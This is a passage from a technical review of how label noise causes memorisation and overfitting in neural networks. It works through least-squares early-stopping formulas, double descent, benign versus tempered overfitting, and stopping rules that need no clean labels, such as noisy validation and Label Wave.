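A real training set usually contains only one label for each image, so memorising every label gives the lowest possible training loss. The example with MAE showed this, and it also holds for cross-entropy. For clear digits at ρ = 0.4, a model that predicts the noisy probabilities exactly gives 0.6 to the correct digit and 0.044 to each wrong one. Its average cross-entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 3.11 = 1.55, while a model that has memorised every label has a loss close to 0. If the network is flexible enough, training will therefore keep moving it towards memorisation, even though the model that predicts the noisy probabilities is better on new data.

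Overfitting also depends on reusing the same examples. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, point out that long training can't cause overfitting if each example is used only once. Every update then follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient on new data. After many passes through one training set, the updates increasingly reflect chance patterns in that set.

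### The trade-off in least squares

Linear regression is simple enough that both kinds of error can be calculated at every moment of training. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) calculate them for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, and all its weights start at zero. Each of the n training labels is a true value plus independent noise with variance σ², and the loss is the squared difference between the predictions and these noisy labels.

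Two-class labels roughly fit this description if the classes are coded as +1 and −1. If a share ρ of the labels is flipped at random, the average observed label is 1 − 2ρ times the true label, and the variance around that average is 4ρ(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.4, the signal shrinks to 0.2 times its original size and the noise has a variance of 0.96.

The calculation becomes easy after a change of coordinates. Instead of the original features, it uses combinations of them, called directions, that are uncorrelated in the training data. Each direction has an eigenvalue s, the average squared size of the inputs along it. If b is the model's weight in one direction and b₀ is the true weight, then

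rate of change of b = s(b₀ − b) + z

The first term pulls the weight towards its true value, and does so faster in directions where the inputs vary more. The second, z, is the push from the noise in this particular training set. It averages zero over all possible training sets and has variance sσ²/n. Starting from b = 0, the solution is

b = (1 − e^(−st)) × (b₀ + z/s)

where t is the training time. The weight approaches b₀ + z/s, which is slightly wrong, and a larger s brings it there sooner. Subtracting b₀, squaring, averaging over the noise and multiplying by s turns the error in the weight into an error in the predictions:

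**excess error = c × e^(−2st) + (σ²/n) × (1 − e^(−st))²**

Here c = s × b₀² is the signal energy, the amount of variation in the true values that lies along this direction. The first term is the error from signal the model has not yet learned, and it falls from c to 0. The second is the error from fitted noise, and it rises from 0 to σ²/n. The total excess error is the sum of both terms over all directions. The formula assumes a fixed design, so it compares predictions with the true values at the training inputs.

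Suppose one strong direction contains all the signal (s = 1, c = 1) and 100 weak directions contain none (s = 0.01, c = 0). Let σ²/n be 0.01. With 101 training examples, the noise variance σ² is 1.01 and the model has exactly enough weights to fit every noisy training value. The last column shows the expected error on those values, calculated from the same solution.

| Training time | Not yet learned | Fitted noise | Total excess error | Training error |
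|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 2.010 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.004 | 0.139 | 1.117 |
| 3.7 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.929 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.905 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.670 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.135 |
| Full fit | 0 | 1.010 | 1.010 | 0 |

By t = 5, the model has moved 99% of the way to its final weight in the strong direction, but only 5% of the way in each weak one. The weights in the weak directions approach their final values later and add only noise. Each of the 100 weak directions adds at most 0.01 to the error, but together they add enough that the fully fitted model does slightly worse than the untrained one, which predicts zero for every input.

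The excess error is lowest at about t = 3.7, when the training error is still 0.93, slightly below the noise variance. Almost all the later improvement in training error comes from fitting noise. In classification, the corresponding warning sign is accuracy on the noisy training labels rising above the 1 − ρ ceiling.

### How noise affects the best stopping time

Setting the derivative of the excess error to zero gives the best stopping time for a single direction:

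t = (1/s) × log(1 + cn/σ²)

The best stopping time is 4.6 for the strong direction and 0 for the weak ones. Training stops for all directions at once, so the overall optimum of 3.7 is a compromise. The noise level has only a mild effect because of the logarithm. With a tenth of the noise, the overall optimum in the example moves from 3.7 to 4.9. Advani and Saxe also found that the best stopping time grows roughly with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio.

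In Baygorrea and Gomes's digit networks, test accuracy also peaked earlier at higher noise rates. A linear model can't predict the exact epoch of each peak, but it explains why training should be shorter when labels are noisier.

### Early stopping as regularisation

Regularisation is any change to training that limits how closely a model can fit its data. Ali and colleagues trace one form, early stopping, back to at least 1974 in applied mathematics and 1989 in neural networks. They also show that, in least squares, stopping at time t is exactly equivalent to penalising the squared weight in each direction by s/(e^(st) − 1).

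At t = 5 in the example, this penalty is 0.007 for the strong direction, which is negligible compared with that direction's eigenvalue. For each weak direction it is 0.195, almost 20 times the eigenvalue s. Early stopping therefore barely constrains the strong direction but keeps the weak ones close to zero. As training continues, the penalty shrinks toward zero in every direction.

Ridge regression instead applies the same penalty λ in every direction and trains to the end. Ali and colleagues proved that the error of gradient flow at time t is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t, for any features. If the true weights are on average equally large in all directions, gradient flow with the best stopping time has between 1 and 1.22 times the error of ridge regression with the best penalty.

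Early stopping can also predict better than ridge regression. In the example, the best ridge penalty, about 0.1, leaves an excess error of 0.025, compared with 0.011 for early stopping. A penalty large enough to suppress the 100 weak directions also shrinks the strong one, which contains all the signal.

### Copying the nearest label

Squared error isn't the same as accuracy, because a predicted value can change a lot without changing the predicted class. A better example of how full fitting affects a classifier is a model that gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. If the two images have the same true class, the copied label is correct with probability 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.4, the model is therefore wrong on about 40% of new images, even though the true class is the most likely label for each.

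Copying one label amounts to drawing a class at random from the flattened probabilities in Olmin and Lindsten's lemma. A good classifier would choose the most likely class instead, and a model has to combine the labels of several similar images to find it.

The table compares the final test accuracies that Baygorrea and Gomes measured on MNIST with the accuracies calculated for two simple rules. The first rule copies one neighbour's label, and the second takes a vote among three neighbours and breaks ties at random. Both calculations assume that all the neighbours have the same true class as the new image.

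| Noise rate | Copy one label | Vote among three | Network after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 92.4% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 60% | 73.3% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 40% | 48.0% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 20% | 21.8% | 20.0% |

At noise rates up to 60%, the network did 3 to 6 points better than copying but worse than the vote. This may be because it still averaged slightly over similar images, despite having memorised almost all the wrong labels. At 80% noise, it did no better than copying. These average accuracies can't prove that the network behaves like a nearest-neighbour rule, since other kinds of mistakes could produce the same results.

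The location of the mistakes is stronger evidence. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) relabelled CIFAR-10 photographs as either "animal" or "object", then changed 30% of the cats to "object", so 3% of all labels were wrong. They trained a large image network until it fitted every label. On the test set, it classified roughly 30% of cats as objects, while the other animals were largely unaffected. The network had never received a "cat" label, so it must have learned for itself that the cat images resembled each other, and then reproduced that group's noise rate.

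Nakkiran and Bansal found similar behaviour in decision trees and in kernel methods, which predict from measures of similarity between examples. They proved their general conjectures only for the rule that copies the label of the nearest training example. They also don't expect more data to solve the problem if the model grows with the dataset and still fits every label. A new image would then have a closer neighbour, but that neighbour's label would be just as likely to be wrong.

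Voting among more neighbours solves it. Among 25 neighbours of the same true class at ρ = 0.4, about 15 have the correct label and about one has each of the nine wrong labels, so the vote is almost always right. Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016) proved in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels* that under symmetric noise, a vote among k neighbours converges at the same rate as with clean labels.

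Using too many neighbours causes underfitting. If the entire training set votes, every image gets the same class whatever it shows, which is right only 10% of the time when ten classes are equally common. Using only one neighbour causes overfitting, because each prediction then depends on a single label, which may be wrong. Predictions also suffer at both extremes of training time.

### When the signal is not in the fast directions

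The least-squares example has a good stopping point mainly because the signal lies in a direction that the model learns fast, while most of the noise is spread over many slow ones. If the same total signal were divided equally among the 100 slow directions, so that c = 0.01 in each, with none in the fast one, the model would fit the signal and the noise in the slow directions at the same speed. At t = 5, it would still underfit badly, with an excess error of 0.92. The excess error would reach its minimum of 0.51 at about t = 69 and then rise to 1.01, so early stopping would still help, but no stopping time would give a good model.

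The noise also has to be independent between examples. The formula puts σ²/n of independent noise in every direction, so most of the noise falls in the slow directions because there are so many of them. Wrong labels that follow a common pattern behave more like signal. If that pattern lies along a fast direction, the model learns it early, and stopping sooner can't remove it without also losing the correct signal in that direction.

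Fitted noise can add more error on new inputs than the fixed-design formula suggests. After full training, the noise in each weight has variance σ²/(ns), which is 0.01 in the fast direction of the example but 1 in each slow one. These large errors have little effect at the training inputs, which hardly vary along the slow directions. If the mean square of new inputs along those directions were twice as large, the final excess error would be 2.01 instead of 1.01. Advani and Saxe calculated the error on new random inputs and likewise found that directions with small eigenvalues cause the worst overfitting. Those directions are also the slowest to learn, so early stopping limits the overfitting they cause.

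Starting the weights at zero also matters. In Advani and Saxe's version, random starting weights add to the error that training has yet to remove. Directions in which the training inputs don't vary have an eigenvalue of zero, so the weights in those directions keep their random starting values.

Neural networks change their own features during training, so the directions and their speeds change too, and the formula is only a rough guide. However, Advani and Saxe found in simulations that the main patterns carried over to nonlinear networks, including some trained on MNIST.

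A wrong label does harm only if fitting it changes the model's predictions for other inputs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, analyse a kernel model that can fit each random label with almost no effect on its predictions for other inputs. In some versions of this model, the test error keeps falling until the model has fitted every label.

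## Does fitting every wrong label always do harm?

Fitting wrong labels usually lowers accuracy on new data, but the harm can be temporary, and in some networks it is too small to see. The main least-squares example in the last section had a single best stopping time. The same formula can also produce a test-error curve with two minima, a simple example of how test error can rise and then recover.

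### Test error that falls twice

In epoch-wise double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues described it in 2019 in large image networks, particularly those trained on noisy labels. They suggested that longer training, like a larger model, raises the number of examples the network can fit almost perfectly, and that test error peaks when that number reaches the size of the training set.

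Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, trace the two descents to parts of the model that learn at different speeds. Each part has its own trade-off between unlearned signal and fitted noise, and so its own error curve and best stopping time. The sum of these curves can have two minima.

Suppose a least-squares model has one fast direction (s = 1) and one slow direction (s = 0.01). Both contain the same amount of signal (c = 1), and the noise is heavy (σ²/n = 0.5). The formula for excess error then gives these values.

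| Training time | Error in the fast direction | Error in the slow direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 3.9 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 1.41 |
| 10.8 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| 110 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Full fit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

By t = 1.2, the model has learned most of the signal in the fast direction. It then fits noise there, and the total rises because the slow direction has barely started to improve. After t = 3.9, the fast direction has little noise left to fit, so progress in the slow direction brings the total down to a much lower minimum. With less noise, the bump disappears, and the total has only one minimum if σ²/n is below about 0.2 in this example.

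Changing the step sizes can also remove the bump. If the updates in the slow direction are 100 times larger, both directions reach their best point at t = 1.1, where the total is 0.67, lower than either minimum in the table. Heckel and Yilmaz proved that, in their linear model, lining up the minima this way gives the lowest error that any choice of step sizes and stopping time can achieve.

Heckel and Yilmaz trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20% random label noise, and its test error fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. Their analysis of the untrained network indicated that the final layer would learn much faster than the layers before it. When they gave the final layer a smaller step size, the double descent disappeared and the lowest test error improved. In ResNet-18, a smaller step size for the later half of the layers also removed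 the double descent.

Heckel and Yilmaz also saw two descents in a two-layer network trained on artificial data without label noise, so wrong labels are not the only possible cause. Again, a smaller step size in the last layer removed the bump.

### How much noise a second descent needs

In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) looked for the conditions that produce a second descent. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several widths, with up to 10% random labels and ten runs for each combination. With no added noise, test error fell throughout training at every width. The narrow networks showed little or no double descent at any noise level.

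At the standard width, a small bump appeared at 2.5% random labels and grew with more noise. Between 2.5% and 5%, the second descent went lower than the first, so the network was best at the end of training. At 10%, the first minimum was lower. A network about one and a half times as wide was still best at the end of training with up to 7.5% random labels.

A common stopping rule ends training when validation accuracy has not improved for a few epochs. This rule would miss the second descent, but in these experiments missing it only mattered at noise rates from 2.5% to 7.5%. Online workers mislabelled about 18% of CIFAR-10 images in Wei and colleagues' study, so a dataset with one worker's label per image would probably have a noise rate well above that range. The range may differ for other networks and for human labelling errors.

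Stephenson and Lee attribute the second descent to useful features that the network learns slowly and that the noise hardly affects. To test this, they kept only the 100 largest patterns of variation in the training images, which removed most of the fine detail. The network could still fit the training labels, and the double descent disappeared, but test error was higher, so the missing detail had been useful.

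In a further experiment, Stephenson and Lee took the features that the network had learned by each epoch and estimated the weights the final layer would have if it alone were trained to the end. Using these weights removed the double descent at every noise level from 0% to 40%. Test error was also lower than with ordinary training whenever some labels were wrong. They count this as evidence against the explanation by Nakkiran and colleagues, because the procedure can fit the whole training set without a peak in test error.

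In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) also study the final layer separately from the features it receives. They took a network that was trained on noisy labels and showed double descent, and trained a new linear classifier on its features at successive points in training. The new classifier predicted the true labels more accurately than the network's own final layer, on both training and test images. The features therefore contained useful information that the final layer did not use.

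The features also deteriorated while test accuracy was falling. Chou and colleagues randomly projected the features into fewer dimensions and found that the number of dimensions needed to keep the classes separable rose. When test accuracy recovered, the features matched the noisy labels more closely than the true ones, so updates to the final layer mostly improved the fit to the noisy labels. A run without label noise showed no double descent and none of these signs.

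These measurements don't fit well with the idea that the network recovers by learning useful features late in training. They also don't explain the recovery, since updates that fit noisy labels should not improve accuracy on clean test images. The evidence about the final layer is stronger, because two groups changed how that layer learned and double descent disappeared both times.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

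A recovery during training is weak evidence of how much harm remains once a model fits every label. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies that harm by what happens to test error as the training set grows without limit.

| Type | Test error with ever more data | A method that fits every label in this way |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Approaches the lowest error that any model could achieve | Averaging all labels, with weights that grow without limit as distance shrinks to zero |
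| Tempered | Settles above the lowest possible error but below that of guessing | Copying the label of the nearest training example |
| Catastrophic | Approaches the error of guessing, or grows without limit when the model predicts numbers | Drawing a polynomial through every noisy point |

In the benign example, each training point's own label has infinite weight at that point, so the model reproduces the label even if it is wrong. A short distance away, many other labels contribute to the average and outweigh the mistake. The wrong label therefore affects only a narrow spike around its point, and these spikes matter less as the training set grows.

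The harm from tempered overfitting can vary widely. Mallinar and colleagues analysed kernel methods that predict a number instead of a class. For the Laplace kernel, a standard similarity measure, their formula gives an excess error that approaches σ²/d, where σ² is the noise variance and d is the number of input dimensions. That is a tenth of the noise variance in 10 dimensions and a hundredth in 100. The formula relies on approximations from physics that the researchers expect to become exact with enough data.

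They also found tempered overfitting in neural networks. They divided CIFAR-10 into animals and vehicles, flipped a share of the labels, and trained a large image network until it fitted all of them. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and it did not come close to zero even when they increased the number of images from 5,000 to 40,000. Even on a task where the true answer was the same for every input, a three-layer network that fitted a few flipped labels failed to learn that answer. On photographs of house numbers, the same large network came close to benign behaviour when they stopped training early, but not when they trained it to fit every label.

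The classification describes the end of training, so it doesn't show whether stopping earlier would have been better. A method can overfit benignly as the data grow and still do slightly better with early stopping at any given dataset size.

### Cats, dogs and automobiles

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová compared the end of training with every earlier point in experiments published in October 2026. Their training set of 7,000 CIFAR-10 photographs contained 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with their original labels, and 1,400 automobiles, each with a fixed label of "cat" or "dog" chosen at random. Nothing about an automobile predicts its label, so a network can fit these labels only by memorising them.

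After each stage of training, they measured test error on 2,000 new cats and dogs, and the share of automobiles whose random label the network failed to predict. That share starts at about half by chance and reaches zero once the network has memorised every automobile.

They compared convolutional networks with two, four and six layers, two deeper residual networks, and a network with fixed random features and a trainable final layer. Each came in three sizes, with roughly 1, 10 and 100 trainable parameters per training image. They trained the fully trainable networks to minimise squared error for 1,500 epochs, without data augmentation or weight decay. Each curve averages about 30 runs.

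Test error eventually rose in the network with fixed features and in the smaller or shallower networks as they memorised the automobiles. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had memorised every automobile, and it hardly rose afterwards, so early stopping would have gained almost nothing.

The same pattern appeared when Boncoraglio and Zdeborová used cross-entropy, data augmentation and a falling learning rate, which is closer to normal practice. It also held with other optimisers, larger batches, training sets of 1,536 to 9,216 images, and automobiles making up as much as 80% of the images. The final test error varied widely between these conditions, but in each run it was close to the lowest value reached during that run.

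However, the automobiles are an unusually mild kind of label noise because none appear in the test set. A network could learn to recognise automobiles as a separate group and memorise their labels without changing its predictions for cats and dogs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with 1,400 randomly labelled cats and dogs in place of the automobiles. At the two larger sizes, the deeper networks again had their lowest average test error after fitting all the random labels. With squared error, though, the test error of some of these networks then rose visibly.

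This repeat is the more relevant test for ordinary label noise, but its noise rate was low. With two classes, half of the random labels are correct by chance, so only about 10% of the training labels were wrong. The runs with far more random labels all used automobiles. The experiment therefore doesn't conflict with the large fall in test accuracy in the digit experiment, where 40% of the labels were wrong.

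The networks also had not finished fitting. They predicted every random label, but their squared error was still falling after 1,500 epochs, so a decline much later is still possible.

### How memorising can leave other predictions alone

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová then looked for a model in which they could prove that fitting every label is best. They chose a kernel model with two classes, separated by a flat boundary in a high-dimensional space. A fraction ε of the training labels are random, and the rest are correct. The number of examples is large and proportional to the number of dimensions.

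Under these conditions, the kernel behaves like the sum of two parts. The rule-learning part compares inputs along directions that all examples share, so what it learns from one example changes predictions for others. The memorising part responds only to the exact training examples, so it can correct the prediction for one of them without changing the prediction for any new input.

Let r be the strength of the rule-learning part divided by that of the memorising part. Training continues until the model fits every label exactly, and the two parts share the work. In a direction with eigenvalue s, the rule-learning part supplies this share of the fit:

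rs / (rs + 1)

For s = 2 and r = 1, the rule-learning part supplies two-thirds of the fit and the memorising part supplies the remaining third. Predictions for new inputs use only the rule-learning part, and they match those of a linear model trained by ridge regression with a penalty of 1/r. The memorising part fits whatever the rule-learning part leaves over, and so acts as built-in regularisation.

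Too little regularisation makes early stopping useful, and too much weakens the rule. The balance is right at the critical ratio

r = 1 / (π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

This is 0.69 when 20% of the labels are random and 0.19 when 50% are, so the memorising part must be stronger when the data are noisier. The paper gives the same condition in terms of the square root of r. There are three regimes.

- **Above the critical ratio**, test error falls and later rises as the rule-learning part fits noise. The best stopping time comes before the model has fitted every label exactly.
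- **Below it**, test error falls until the end, so early stopping can't help. The final error is still higher than it could be, because the rule-learning part is too weak.
- **At the critical ratio**, test error also falls until the end, and the final value is lower than any other kernel of this type can reach at any stopping time.

The critical ratio depends only on the share of random labels. The amount of data and the size of the starting weights affect how much early stopping helps, but not whether it does. The benefit can be small. For a kernel with r = 0.53, early stopping helps once more than 26% of the labels are random, and the contour lines on the paper's map of the benefit run from 0.1 to only 0.4 percentage points.

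Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also tried kernels on photographs of cats, dogs and automobiles. Some kernels clearly benefited from early stopping, and others showed little or no late rise in error. The kernels that didn't need early stopping weren't always the most accurate, which matches the theory's prediction for ratios below the critical one.

The proof shows that fitting all the random labels can be the best choice, but it doesn't explain the deep networks. This kernel is fixed before training, while a network learns its own features, and nobody has shown that large networks arrive at a similar division of work. The theory also assumes that the true boundary has no special relation to the directions in which the inputs vary most. That assumption may not hold for real images, which could change the critical ratio.

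### When larger models do worse

Using the largest network available, as the automobile experiment might suggest, can increase test loss. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman found this in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* by training networks of many widths and plotting the final test loss against width. With few wrong labels, the widest networks usually did best. With enough noise relative to the number of examples, the loss rose again at large widths, which they call the final ascent. This rise is visible only when networks of different sizes are compared, so it can't appear in the learning curve of a single network.

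They explain it with a linear network whose first layer is random. Error from signal that the model can't represent falls as the network gets wider. Label noise adds error that keeps growing with width and is proportional to the noise variance divided by the number of examples. Once that ratio is large enough, a network of intermediate width has the lowest test loss.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10 with 60% noise, the ascent appeared when they trained on a twentieth of the images but not when they trained on a fifth. When they trained on all the images with 40% noise, the loss kept falling as width increased if the noise was symmetric, but rose at large widths if it was class-dependent.

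Regularisation made the ascent more common. One set of CIFAR-10 networks trained with 20% noise showed an ordinary double descent as width increased, but doubling the weight penalty produced a final ascent. Liu and colleagues' loss for preventing memorisation also produced an ascent, at 40% symmetric noise on the full dataset. This doesn't mean that these methods do harm, because in Xue and colleagues' analysis, stronger regularisation lets networks of intermediate width reach a lower loss, which makes the widest ones look worse by comparison.

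Most of these results concern test loss, which can rise without any change in accuracy if a network becomes more confident in its mistakes. They are also compatible with the automobile experiment, because a very wide network may show no late decline in test performance during its own training and still perform worse than a narrower one at the end.

Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Realistic Deep Learning May Not Fit Benignly*, trained ResNet-101, a very deep image network, on ImageNet without adding any noise. They trained it for 160 epochs instead of the usual 90, and late in training the validation loss rose while the training loss kept falling. ResNet-18 fitted all of CIFAR-10 in 200 epochs without a similar rise.

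They blame the wrong labels already in ImageNet and the network's limited size, roughly ten parameters per image. Guo found that wrong labels are far more common in ImageNet's validation set than in CIFAR-10's test set, which fits this explanation. The comparison can't confirm it, because the two datasets also differ in number of classes and the two networks differ in depth.

Wen and colleagues support the explanation with a proof for a linear classifier whose number of parameters is a fixed multiple of the number of examples. As the number of examples grows, the fully trained classifier's error approaches zero if all labels are correct, but stays above a positive constant if a fixed share of them is wrong. Even with those wrong labels, stopping training at the right time would bring the error towards zero. Earlier proofs of benign overfitting let the number of parameters grow faster than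 the number of examples.

They also flipped between 10% and 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained ResNet-18 again. Validation accuracy rose, fluctuated for a while and then fell sharply, with a steeper fall at higher noise rates. A shortage of parameters probably did not cause the fall. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, or more than 200 per image, while some networks that showed no late decline in the automobile experiment had only 100 per image. The kind of noise more plausibly explains the difference, because the wrong labels in this experiment were on the same ten classes that were in the test set.

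### What the end of a curve can show

If clean test accuracy falls while the memorised fraction rises, fitting wrong labels is the likely cause. The decline may still be temporary. In the two-direction example, a run that ended at t = 5 would show the error reach a minimum and then rise, as in ordinary overfitting, but would end before the lower minimum at t = 110.

Training a little longer would not reveal it either. The error does not return to its first minimum until t = 10.8, about nine times as long as the model took to reach that minimum. A rule that stops training after a few epochs without improvement would end the run long before then.

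A plateau in test accuracy is informative only if the model has already fitted the wrong labels, in which case fitting them has caused no further overall loss of accuracy. If many wrong labels remain unfitted, accuracy may still fall, and a learning rate close to zero can flatten the curve before it does. A plateau also doesn't show that the wrong labels were harmless, because the same network might have reached a much higher accuracy with correct labels. It doesn't show whether fitting noise has made the model easier to fool with deliberately altered inputs, either.

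If test performance improves a second time, at least part of the earlier decline was temporary, but the final model may still be worse than an earlier one. Finding out requires comparing the two minima directly, on clean test labels or a good substitute. The result applies only to similar runs, because in Stephenson and Lee's experiments a few more percentage points of noise could reverse it.

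## How can training be stopped in time without clean test labels?

Researchers who study label noise usually know the true labels of their test images, so they can see which epoch was best. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 survey, describes accuracy on clean examples as the usual measure of a method's robustness. In the digit experiment at a noise rate of 40%, the model did best on clean test labels after about five epochs. Someone with only noisy labels can't find that point this way.

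In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) object that many CIFAR-10 experiments tune their settings on 10,000 clean images, which few practitioners would have. The highest accuracy on a test curve is also slightly too optimistic, because one epoch may do well on the test images by chance. We can therefore treat that accuracy as an upper limit and judge a stopping rule by how close it comes.

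### Validation on noisy labels

The simplest substitute for clean test labels is noisy validation, which means holding back some of the noisy data and measuring how often the network predicts the given labels. This works because the network hasn't trained on the held-out examples, so it can't have memorised their wrong labels.

Let a be the network's clean accuracy, and suppose the noise is symmetric with K classes. A held-out label is correct with probability 1 − ρ, and the network then matches it with probability a. If the label is wrong, the network can match it only by making a mistake and landing on the same wrong class, which has probability (1 − a)/(K − 1). Adding the two cases gives

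**noisy accuracy = (1 − ρ)a + ρ(1 − a)/(K − 1)**

Each extra point of clean accuracy changes the noisy accuracy by 1 − ρK/(K − 1) points, the same factor that appeared in the proof for symmetric losses. This factor is positive whenever ρ is below (K − 1)/K. In that case, the epoch with the highest expected noisy accuracy also has the highest clean accuracy, and finding it doesn't require knowing ρ.

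The table applies the formula to the clean test accuracies that Baygorrea and Gomes measured on MNIST.

| Noise rate | Slope | Clean accuracy, best and final | Expected noisy accuracy, best and final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.78 | 97.3% → 85.5% | 77.9% → 68.7% |
| 40% | 0.56 | 96.5% → 65.9% | 58.1% → 41.1% |
| 60% | 0.33 | 94.8% → 43.0% | 38.3% → 21.0% |
| 80% | 0.11 | 86.3% → 20.0% | 18.5% → 11.1% |

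At 40% label noise, accuracy on the noisy validation labels falls by 17 points while accuracy on the noisy training labels rises from 59.1% to 98.7%. A practitioner can plot both curves without clean labels and detect overfitting when they diverge.

At 80% noise, a 66-point fall in clean accuracy appears as a 7-point fall in accuracy measured against the noisy labels. Smaller differences are very hard to detect. With 500 held-out examples, a one-point change in clean accuracy changes the expected number of predictions that match the noisy labels by about 2.8 at 40% noise, but by about 0.6 at 80%. Estimating a clean accuracy of 90% with the same precision takes about 15 times as many examples at 80% noise as at 40%.

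### How far the guarantee extends

Chen and colleagues proved a more general result. They assume that every image has one certain true class, that the noise depends only on that class, and that the correct label is still the most common one in each class. A perfect classifier then has the highest possible accuracy on the noisy distribution, 1 − ρ. They also limit how bad a classifier close to that ceiling can be:

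clean error ≤ (1 − ρ − noisy accuracy) / lead

The lead is the smallest difference, across classes, between the share of correct labels and the share of the most common wrong label. Under symmetric noise at 40%, the lead is 0.6 − 0.044 = 0.556, which is the slope in the table. The two sides of the inequality are equal in this case, so the theorem agrees exactly with the simple formula.

Under pair-flip noise at 40%, the correct label's probability exceeds the flipped label's by only 0.2, and noisy accuracy no longer ranks imperfect models reliably. Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, point out that Chen and colleagues' theorem identifies the best classifier but doesn't show which of two other classifiers is better. Suppose one model has a clean accuracy of 90% and all its mistakes follow the direction of the flips. Its noisy accuracy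 is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%. A second model has a clean accuracy of 95% but makes its mistakes in other directions, so its noisy accuracy is 0.95 × 0.6 = 57%. Noisy validation would therefore favour the first model, even though it is less accurate on clean labels. The objection doesn't apply to symmetric noise, where the direction of the mistakes makes no difference on average.

Chen and colleagues also calculated how many held-out examples are enough. With 1,000, there is at least a 99% chance that a given model's true noisy accuracy is no more than 4.8 points below the measured one. They call this limit very tight, but it is wider for clean accuracy. Dividing by the slope of noisy against clean accuracy gives 8.6 points at 40% symmetric noise and 43 points at 80%.

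Their experiments support noisy validation more strongly than this limit does. They trained a large image network on CIFAR-10 and held back 5,000 of the 50,000 noisily labelled training images for validation. At 40% symmetric noise, clean test accuracy was 74.2% at the last epoch and 90.1% at the epoch with the best noisy validation score. When they flipped 40% of the labels in some classes to a similar class, the gain was smaller, from 79.5% to 89.1%. The network trained with generalised cross-entropy at 40% symmetric noise had not overfitted much, and choosing an epoch this way made almost no difference (92.7% and 92.5%).

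On Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing photographs with naturally noisy labels, choosing the epoch with 14,000 noisy labels gave 69.1% accuracy, and choosing it with 14,000 clean labels gave 69.0%. This is weaker evidence for using noisy labels than it seems, because the last epoch was only about one point worse, so even a poor choice would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

Noisy validation also assumes that a network can't learn to predict errors in the held-out labels from errors in the training labels, which may be false when the errors are human mistakes.

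### Label Wave

Holding back data leaves less for training. Yuan and colleagues designed Label Wave to avoid this by using prediction changes, which tend to fall while a network learns the task and rise when it starts to fit many wrong labels. The algorithm needs neither clean labels nor held-out examples:

1. After each epoch, predict a class for every training example and count how many predictions have changed since the previous epoch.
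2. Average this count over the last *k* epochs to smooth out random variation.
3. If the average is the lowest so far, save the network.
4. If the average has failed to reach a new low *p* times in a row, stop and return the saved network.

Suppose the counts in six successive epochs are 9,000, 5,000, 3,000, 3,400, 4,000 and 4,600. With *k* = 2, the averages from the second epoch onwards are 7,000, 4,000, 3,200, 3,700 and 4,300. The lowest average is at the fourth epoch, so with *p* = 2 the algorithm stops after the sixth and returns the network from the fourth. Without smoothing, it would have chosen the third. Smoothing protects against chance dips, but here it delays the choice by one epoch.

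Yuan and colleagues compared the network chosen by Label Wave with the best one from the same kind of run. On CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% symmetric noise, the chosen network's test accuracy was 0.25 to 0.93 points lower. The gap was 0.25 points on the deliberately bad set of human labels for CIFAR-10, 0.44 on Clothing1M and 0.51 on a collection of news articles. Two other entries can't be right as printed, because they give the chosen network a higher accuracy than the run's maximum.

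They also compared Label Wave with validation on held-out training data. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise and cross-entropy, Label Wave reached 81.6% test accuracy. Validation reached 80.3% with 5% of the data held back and 77.4% with 30% held back. Most of that decline comes from training on fewer images, not from choosing the wrong epoch. When they trained with Liu and colleagues' loss for preventing memorisation, Label Wave's advantage over validation with 5% held back was only 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs.

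Yuan and colleagues report that the method needs a clear minimum in prediction changes, so it fails when these changes never rise again, as can happen with few wrong labels or strong regularisation. They add that early stopping may be unnecessary in such cases. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found no visible benefit from early stopping in large, deep networks, even with many random labels.

A more serious failure is to miss overfitting that does occur. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that Label Wave did this on CIFAR-10 with human labels. The paper's own measure, based on how well the training gradients align with the network's weights, chose an epoch very close to the one that validation accuracy would have chosen. Yet Label Wave came within 0.25 points of the best epoch in Yuan and colleagues' tests on human labels.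 The reason for this discrepancy is unclear, though differences in the network or its regularisation could explain it. Good results with Label Wave on one set-up therefore don't guarantee good results on another, even with the same images.

### Testing how easily a network fits random labels

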